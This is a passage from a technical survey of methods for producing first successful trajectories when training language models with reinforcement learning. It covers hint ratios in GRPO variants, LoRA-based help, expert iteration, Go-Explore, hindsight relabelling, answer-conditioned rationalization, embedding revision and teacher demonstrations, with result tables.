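Before the first gradient step, π and μ are the same network, so the product of these ratios over a whole solution is e^(−ρ), where ρ is the solution's hint reliance. Solutions that the model could easily have found without the hint therefore keep most of their weight, while those that depend on the hint lose nearly all of it.

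If p is the success rate without the hint and q the success rate with it, the exact correction gives successes an average weight of p/q and failures an average weight of (1 − p)/(1 − q). With p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, these weights are 0.002 and about 2. A group of sixteen attempts with the hint then has eight successes on average, with a total weight of 0.016. Without the hint, the group would average 0.016 successes, each with a weight of 1, so the total is the same. As with demonstrations, the exact correction gives the ordinary gradient of p, so the hint can make the estimate less noisy but can't make the gradient larger.

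*Off-Context GRPO* suggests that failures can still provide an update when p is close to zero, but their effects mostly cancel on average, as they do without hints.

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, used the same ratio a year earlier, with hints from GPT-4o whenever all attempts failed. They report gains of up to 4% over GRPO. In their theorem, the extra improvement from hints on a problem is proportional to

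(1 − p)ᵏ · p

where k is the number of attempts, multiplied by the average advantage of the hinted attempts. If that advantage is constant and k is 8, the expression is largest at p = 1/9 and zero at p = 0. By this measure, hints help most with problems that the model already solves fairly often.

The weights can also vary too much. *Off-Context GRPO* assumes that each token of the hint changes the log-probability of the next solution token by at most η. For a hint of n tokens, the variance of the ratio for one solution token is then at most e^(2nη) − 1. With η = 0.01, this limit is 0.5 for a 20-token hint and 54 for a 200-token one. The product of the ratios over a whole solution can vary far more. The paper therefore recommends the shortest hint that produces a success.

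The actual algorithm clips the ratios and applies them token by token, so it doesn't follow the exact gradient. This may be why it can learn where the exact correction would leave almost no signal to learn from. The main experiments used solution prefixes as the privileged text, on problems that each model had failed 64 times. The table gives average accuracy on three maths tests and, in brackets, on the training problems. The middle column is a version of POPE, which keeps the help in the prompt during the update.

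| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO | POPE | *Off-Context GRPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 27.8% (1.0%) | 30.3% (6.8%) | 31.7% (6.2%) |
| 3 billion | 23.5% (1.0%) | 24.0% (6.1%) | 25.2% (1.3%) |
| 1.5 billion | 17.6% (1.8%) | 17.9% (2.9%) | 19.4% (2.5%) |

The correction improved the test scores, but it didn't help the models solve more of the hard training problems than POPE did. The 3B model hardly learned these problems, as one would expect from the small weights. The results for the two smaller models come from single runs.

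Hints worked less well than prefixes. Across five tests, the 7B model averaged 28.3% with GRPO, 28.0% with hints chosen before training, and 29.7% with hints chosen during training.

Zhang and colleagues had tried the same kind of ratio in Scaf-GRPO and reached the opposite conclusion. Training with the ratio scored 47.3%, above GRPO's 45.2% but well below the 50.9% they got by keeping the hint in the prompt. Their groups contain only one hinted attempt, which is the only success, so when the ratio shrinks that attempt's weight, it removes most of what the model could learn. In *Off-Context GRPO*, by contrast, all the attempts in a guided group see the help.

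A method can also remove the hint and skip the correction, as *Beacon* (2026) does for models that reason about images with tools. It keeps the hinted attempts but replaces the hinted prompt with the original one for the update. A successful attempt then has its full weight no matter how unlikely it was without the hint, so the method resembles SFT on the model's own hinted solutions. When *Off-Context GRPO* tested an uncorrected update of this kind, the gradients grew and the reward eventually collapsed.

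### Temporary help in the weights

Ding's method, LSPO, puts the help into the model's weights instead of its prompt, using a LoRA adapter, a small, removable set of extra weights. When a batch contains problems on which all sixteen attempts failed, LSPO trains a new adapter on their reference solutions for four steps of SFT, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The model then retries those problems with the adapter attached. Each success replaces a failure in that problem's group of attempts, and GRPO updates only the original weights. LSPO then discards the adapter.

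The prompt is the same throughout, so the model has no hint to copy or refer to. But the adapter changes the probabilities, so a successful attempt must again be weighted by a ratio, this time of the probabilities without the adapter to those with it. Ding keeps the adapter small so that the two stay close. If a solution is very unlikely without the adapter, its unlikely tokens still get little weight.

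In five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the adapter produced at least one success in 4,680 of 10,864 failed groups, or 43%. Only 5.8% of the new attempts succeeded. Ding doesn't report how many groups a second round of sixteen attempts would have rescued without the adapter. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a second round would rescue the group 28% of the time.

Averaged over four maths tests and several values of k, pass@k was 59.9% with LSPO and 56.1% without it. Each figure uses the best score from any point in training, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance, although Ding chose the scores for both methods this way. The adapter learns from solutions that include the final answers, so it may sometimes make the right answer more likely without improving the reasoning. Ding notes that lucky guesses are more likely when the possible answers are small whole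 numbers.

### Dependence on hints

NuRL, Scaf-GRPO and HiLL need no schedule for withdrawing hints, because they stop giving hints for a problem once the model can solve it alone. Their test scores come from prompts without hints, so at least some of the benefit remains after the hints are gone. When NuRL trained Qwen, the share of training problems that the model could solve without a hint rose from 66% to 70%, while it stayed at about 66% with GRPO.

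Zhang and colleagues counted how often a problem went from needing a hint to being solved without one. This happened 2,670 times with a 1.5B model, while plain GRPO turned a failed problem into a solved one 1,123 times. With the 7B model, the counts were 483 and 434. The 7B model had the largest gain in test scores, so this small difference is another reason to doubt the size of that gain.

Early hints seem to encourage dependence. When Scaf-GRPO gave hints from the start of training, the 7B model averaged 46.2% instead of 50.9%. Delaying them for 10% to 40% of training gave an average of at least 49.5%.

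The evidence on hints that reveal more of the solution is more mixed. Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of help and found that general clues worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, an explanation of the answer, and the answer itself. Models that saw the answer often just learned to repeat it. In Scaf-GRPO, giving only concrete solution steps lowered the average to 48.4%, still better than no hints. Leaving those steps out lowered it to 48.0%, a larger drop than from leaving out either of the other two kinds of hint. Unlike the answer, a solution step leaves the model part of the problem to solve.

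*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) reports an average of 62.6% when hints are gradually removed during training and 60.8% when they stay. The paper presents this as evidence against dependence on hints, but a model that depended on permanent hints would show the same pattern. In a more convincing test, deliberately misleading hints lowered accuracy by at most 3.9 points on AIME 2024 and 2.7 on MATH-500. The reward discourages a model from following a wrong hint, because doing so leads to a wrong answer, but it does not discourage a model from relying on a correct hint that reveals too much.

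## Producing successful trajectories without a human demonstrator

Most prefixes and hints come from an existing correct solution. For many tasks, nobody has written one, or writing thousands would cost too much. A program then has to find the first successes itself or get them from another program.

### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

The simplest way is to keep trying until an attempt succeeds, which takes 1/p attempts on average. The table assumes 10,000 tokens per attempt.

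| Success probability p | Attempts on average | Attempts for a 95% chance | Tokens on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 million |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 3 million | 10 billion |

For a training set of 1,000 such problems, the totals are 10 billion and 10 trillion tokens. A well-funded project can afford the first, while the second is about the size of some pretraining datasets.

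Rejection sampling draws many attempts, keeps those that pass the checker and trains on them. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) proves that the number of attempts this method needs per problem is proportional to the starting model's coverage parameter, apart from logarithmic factors. One of these factors comes from the number of problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of solving one problem, but the same chance of solving all of 1,000 problems takes about 9,900 attempts at each.

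A stored success can be reused in many later updates, so it has to be found only once. PrefixRL, for example, took its prefixes from the base model's rare successes.

When p is very small, most successes may be accidents. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in 1,000 tries. If a model finds a valid solution once in a million attempts and otherwise guesses, about 999 of every 1,000 correct answers are guesses, no matter how many attempts are sampled.

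### Expert iteration

Expert iteration repeats rejection sampling in rounds, training the model after each one. The model attempts every problem, a checker keeps the successful attempts, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on them produces the model for the next round. If the success probability p on a problem rises from 0.001 to 0.01 in one round, the expected number of attempts per success falls from 1,000 to 100.

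Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a simple form of this in *STaR* with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model wrote one solution per problem, and the experimenters retrained the original model on all the solutions with correct answers. They point out that this approximates REINFORCE with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline, because failed attempts have no effect on the model.

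The loop therefore has the same weakness as the policy gradient. If p is zero on a problem, that problem never enters the training data, and the model can improve on it only by learning from other problems. In one experiment, the model added two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each step. It generally stayed poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Progress stops when the model has learned all it can from the problems it solves. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't begin to improve through this loop even on addition.

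Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling with more randomness to find new successes consistently made the final model worse. The extra randomness produced more correct answers from faulty reasoning, and on addition problems the written steps eventually became meaningless.

Training on every success can also stall the loop. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) trains a model to write formal proofs one step at a time, and warns of stagnation and mode collapse, in which the model produces only a few kinds of output. Easy problems are probably part of the reason. With 100 attempts at each problem, one with p = 0.5 yields about 50 solutions and one with p = 0.01 yields about one, so about 98% of the training data comes from the easier problem. The paper's remedy is to filter the successful steps and retrain the whole model when progress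 stops.

### Planners that find a path

In a simulator, a planner can search for a successful path without a trained policy. *Learning from Demonstration without Demonstrations* (Blau, Morere and Francis, 2021) describes one such planner, P2D2, which builds a tree of states from the starting state. At each step, it picks a random point in the space of possible states and finds the closest state in the tree. It restores the simulator to that state, takes one random action and adds the resulting state to the tree. When a branch reaches the goal, the actions along it form a demonstration.

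The tree spreads quickly because situations next to large unexplored regions are closest to many random points, so the planner extends them often. After finding several demonstrations, P2D2 trains a policy to imitate them and then improves it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Blau and colleagues tested P2D2, which learns from demonstrations generated by a planner, on seven control tasks with sparse rewards, including one where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They ran each method ten times. P2D2 learned faster and reached higher final scores than the same algorithms without demonstrations, even when the planner's steps were counted. On some tasks, at least a quarter of the runs without demonstrations never rose above the minimum score. On three tasks, they could also compare the planner's paths with expert demonstrations from a hand-built solver.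 Policies that imitated the planner's rougher paths started out worse than those that imitated the expert, but caught up before training converged.

Blau and colleagues also prove that the chance of having found no path after k steps is at most

ae^(−bk)

for some positive constants a and b. This alone doesn't show that the planner is fast, because k independent random attempts also all fail with probability at most e^(−pk). What matters is the size of b, which shrinks as the state has more dimensions. The tasks ranged from 2 dimensions for the car to 78 for a simulated hand, and the planner needed more steps in the larger ones. The paper leaves Atari games to future work.

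A planner's solution can also be a poor demonstration. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier study in which SFT on a planner's optimal plans didn't help language models with unfamiliar kinds of problems. This may be because a finished plan doesn't show the alternatives the planner tried and rejected. Similarly, the shortest paths in *PIRLNav* didn't show the robot how to search. The 2025 paper's method instead trains a model on its own plans after an external program has confirmed that they work, so the model must first produce a working plan itself.

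### Go-Explore

Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore* by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), used search successfully on Atari games. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, each with the actions that led there. It repeatedly picks a situation from the archive, restores the game to that moment and takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action with 95% probability so that the character tends to keep moving in one direction. It adds any new situation to the archive.

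Storing every screen would take too much memory, so Go-Explore shrinks each one to a coarse grey image and groups the images that look alike into a cell. When Go-Explore reaches a known cell with a higher score or in fewer steps, it replaces the old route with the new one.

The archive saves time much as backward starts do. If random play has a 10% chance of getting past each of the five obstacles before the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that can restart after each obstacle needs about 50 attempts instead of 100,000, plus those it spends on dead ends.

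The search produces lists of actions that work only if the game responds the same way each time. Go-Explore therefore has a second phase that uses a version of the backward method to train a policy on trajectories from ten searches. The game has sticky actions during this phase, so the policy learns to cope with disturbances. All the policy scores below are from games with sticky actions.

| Game | Average human player | Best earlier result | Search | Trained policy |
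|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall! | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |

Salimans and Chen had failed to train a policy to get through a whole demonstration of Pitfall! or Gravitar. Go-Explore may have succeeded where they failed because it used several demonstrations. *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, shows a training run on Montezuma's Revenge that failed with one demonstration and another that succeeded with ten.

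A stricter test used a simulated robot arm and a pass-or-fail reward. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. PPO never earned a reward in a billion frames. Neither did an algorithm with a novelty bonus, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found successful trajectories for all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

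The result depends heavily on the choice of cells. The archive discards situations that differ in important ways if the cells are too broad, and fills with near-duplicates if they are too narrow. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by the character's position, room, level and keys, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. The robot's cells also relied on task-specific knowledge, including whether the gripper held the object.

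Go-Explore also needs a way to return to stored situations. If a simulator can't restore them, a policy can learn to return to them, but this is slower. The policy-based version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge with the same kind of cells.

With a language model, returning to an earlier state is easy, but it is hard to tell whether two unfinished solutions belong in the same cell. Count-based novelty bonuses have the same problem.

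### Treating a failure as a success at another goal

A failed attempt at one goal may be a successful attempt at another. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses this to create successes without search. The policy receives the goal as part of its input. After each attempt, the algorithm stores the original attempt and a copy in which the goal is replaced with a situation the agent reached.

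Suppose the agent starts with the bits 0000 and has four steps to reach 1100, flipping one bit per step. It flips the first, third, first and fourth bits, passing through 1000, 1010 and 0010 and ending at 0011, so the attempt fails. In a copy of the attempt, the goal is changed to 0011, so the last flip earns the reward. From many such copies, the policy can learn to flip whichever bits differ from the goal, which also works for 1100.

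With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible goals, or about a trillion for n = 40, so random attempts almost never succeed. DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action from stored data, solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Relabelling also let a simulated robot arm learn to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target, with only a binary reward. DDPG without relabelling learned none of these tasks. (For lifting, half of the training attempts started with the box already in the gripper.)

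Results depend on the ratio of relabelled to real data. On the robot tasks, four or eight relabelled copies of each step worked best, and more than eight made the results worse because too little of the data had the original goals. Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar limit for a program that combines relabelling with AlphaZero's search. Too few copies gave the program too little reward to learn from, and too many made it unstable.

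Relabelling is harder to combine with PPO or GRPO because the agent chose its actions while aiming at a different goal, which makes the copies off-policy. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) adapts the idea to policy gradients. With 8 bits, the version with a learned baseline found an excellent policy more than 400 batches earlier than ordinary training, but the policy then got worse. The paper's tentative explanation is that the baseline was still very inaccurate at that point.

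Relabelling rarely fits mathematics problems. A solver who counts (0, 0) twice on the AIME problem gets 118. Relabelling this attempt would require a problem whose answer is 118 and for which the same derivation is valid. Nobody knows of such a problem, and there may not be one, because the derivation contains a mistake. In the bit-flipping task, by contrast, every sequence of actions is a valid route to the state where it ends.

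The star-graph puzzle would suit relabelling better. If the model follows two real connections and then invents one, the first three nodes are still a correct path to the third node, so they could serve as the answer to an easier question about the same network.

### Working backwards from a known answer

Mathematics problems often come with an answer but no worked solution. When the model fails a problem, Zelikman and colleagues add the correct answer to the prompt and ask the model for the reasoning, a step they call rationalization. If the new attempt reaches that answer, they remove the answer from the prompt and add the problem and reasoning to the training data.

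One round with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit addition from less than 1% to 32%, and the model could learn to add numbers of several lengths at once. Rationalization also raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, from 68.8% to 72.5%.

Rationalization helped much less on GSM8K, where it raised accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%, and the run with rationalization also had ten extra rounds. Rationalized solutions covered only about 37 of the 7,473 training problems (0.5%). Giving GPT-J the answer to a multi-step word problem apparently wasn't enough for it to produce steps that led there.

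*EvoCoT* (2025) also has a model write its own reasoning for known answers, then uses that reasoning in a curriculum. Most of the gains came in the first one or two rounds. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 51.2 to 53.5, then slipped to 52.9. Llama3.1-8B improved slightly in the first round and declined after that, perhaps because it couldn't write good enough reasoning even when given the answers.

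### Revising a failed attempt

Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, use the answer to repair a failed attempt without showing it to the model. They split the attempt into its first 80%, called r, and the rest, called c. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the embeddings of r to minimise

log P(c) − log P(answer) − 0.1 log P(r)

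All three probabilities depend on the adjusted embeddings. The first term makes the failed ending less likely, the second makes the correct answer more likely after a phrase such as "the final answer is", and the third keeps the text close to ordinary language. The model then writes a new ending. If that ending reaches the right answer, the method converts the adjusted embeddings back to the nearest tokens.

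Without another constraint, the optimiser could encode the answer in embeddings that correspond to no real text. Each update therefore moves an embedding a small way towards a real token's embedding. The step size falls from 10% to about 2% over ten updates, so the original token still has at least 66% of the weight at the end. Many positions probably turn back into their original tokens. This would explain why the new endings often contain phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider", since the model is continuing from reasoning that is still partly wrong. The finished trajectory then contains both a mistake and its correction.

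Guo and colleagues tested the method on problems that a model had failed 32 times in a row. With the method, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved about 40% of them at least once. More sampling alone would probably have solved some of them too. The table shows average results on four maths tests after training only on such problems.

| Method | 1.5B model, 1 attempt | 1.5B model, 32 attempts | 8B model, 1 attempt | 8B model, 32 attempts |
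|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.1% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 64.4% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 14.7% | 44.8% | 19.4% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7% | 50.7% | 21.0% | 58.9% |
| SFT on revised solutions | 17.6% | 50.5% | 21.3% | 64.5% |
| GRPO with revised solutions | 18.1% | 53.5% | 22.6% | 65.1% |

For the smaller model, revision took 7.2 hours, compared with 9.6 for doubling the group size. But its gains over larger groups are modest with a single attempt. With 32 attempts, about half of the smaller model's improvement over no training comes from solving four more of the sixty AIME problems. Training on the full set, including easier problems, also helped the 8B model far more. Plain GRPO then reached 32.8% with one attempt, and revision raised this to 35.8%.

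Splitting a problem into parts is another way to use what the model can already do. TD-Grokking, a method from 2026, takes a problem on which the model earns no reward and breaks it into parts that the model can solve. Suppose a problem has three parts and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. A complete solution then takes a million attempts on average, while solving the parts separately takes about 300. This reduction requires a way to check each part separately and a split whose parts are easier than the whole.

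### Right answers with invalid reasoning

A checker that tests only the answer can't detect invalid steps before it. Such steps are a greater risk when the model is given the answer in advance. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) reports a test on 197 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 64 times each. Putting the answer in the prompt yielded four solutions with correct answers for every problem, while the paper's own method, SSR, found correct solutions for only 147. The perfect yield is weak evidence of valid reasoning, because a model can always copy an answer from its prompt.

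Suppose a model's prompt includes the correct answer, and the model always gives that answer but derives it properly only 2% of the time. Then 98% of the trajectories counted as successful contain an unjustified jump to the answer. A model trained to imitate them learns to make the same kind of jump, and without the correct answer in its prompt, it will usually reach a wrong answer.

Zelikman and colleagues found many explanations of this kind on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options is right 20% of the time. Some only asserted that the question implied the answer. Written addition was less prone to this problem because a mistake in the steps nearly always led to a wrong total, though less reliably when the model could see the correct total. They leave filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem.

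Guo and colleagues measured how much damage such training can do. In one comparison method, the student learned to match the token probabilities of a teacher, which was a copy of the model with the answer in its prompt. The small model's average accuracy with one attempt per problem fell from 16.1% without training to 7.1%. When they removed the restriction that keeps the revised embeddings close to real tokens, it fell to 3.8%. The training signal contained the correct answer in both cases.

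Formal proofs largely avoid this problem because a program checks every step. Software tests offer less protection. According to *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), audits have found that passing the tests can overstate correctness when the tests are weak or the task description gives away the solution.

### Stronger models as demonstrators

A stronger model, the teacher, can solve a problem without seeing the answer first and supply reasoning that the student would almost never produce. If the teacher solves a problem 30% of the time and the student once in a million attempts, a demonstration takes about three attempts instead of a million. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher in several of the earlier experiments.

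The teacher's style can still differ from the student's, which affects later reinforcement learning as much as it does with human demonstrations. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) also points out that developers training their most capable model may have no stronger model to use as a teacher. Its method works without one. When every attempt at a problem fails, it lists the model's wrong answers in the prompt, warns against them and has the model try again.

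For example, say a model answers 118 to the AIME problem 60% of the time and 117 only 3.9% of the time. If the warning stops it from answering 118 and the other answers keep their proportions, the chance of 117 rises to 3.9/40, or about 10%. If the model never answers 117 without the warning, ruling out 118 alone leaves the chance of 117 at zero.

### Long trajectories in software tasks

First successes are especially rare for agents that use tools over many steps. In SWE-bench, a widely used test, an agent gets a description of a problem in a real program and has to read files, run commands and edit the code until the tests pass. If a repair takes 100 actions and each has a 95% chance of being good enough, only about 0.6% of attempts succeed.

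Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's successful attempts. *SWE-Next* (2026) selected 3,700 trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. It kept both clean successes and recoveries, in which at least one test failed before the final repair. Training on recoveries may reduce the compounding errors that imitation is prone to.

A passing test doesn't measure how efficiently the agent worked. An agent that reads twenty irrelevant files can pass the same tests as one that goes straight to the bug. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that many trajectories contain repeated tool calls and pointless exploration, which the student learns to imitate. *From Patches to Trajectories* therefore selects training data by the usefulness of each step and by length. Training on only 1,800 trajectories raised the success rate by up to 10.8 points over SFT on all passing trajectories,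 and made the agent about 15% cheaper to run. *SWE-Prime* (2026) also reports better performance from a carefully chosen 10% of the successful trajectories.

The tools and prompt format around the agent matter too, because a student trained in one setup may meet unfamiliar situations in another. *SWE-AGILE* (2026) started with 2,200 trajectories from an existing dataset, whose missing reasoning a larger model had written. It then added another 200, collected in the same setup later used for reinforcement learning.

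A guide may not need to be stronger than the student if it has better information. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) derives hints from known correct solutions after an agent fails, lets the agent try again, and trains it on the new successes. The agent learned more efficiently this way than through plain rejection sampling or several methods in which another model guided the new attempts. That guide, DeepSeek-V3, had access to the correct solutions but did worse on SWE-bench Verified than the agent it was helping.
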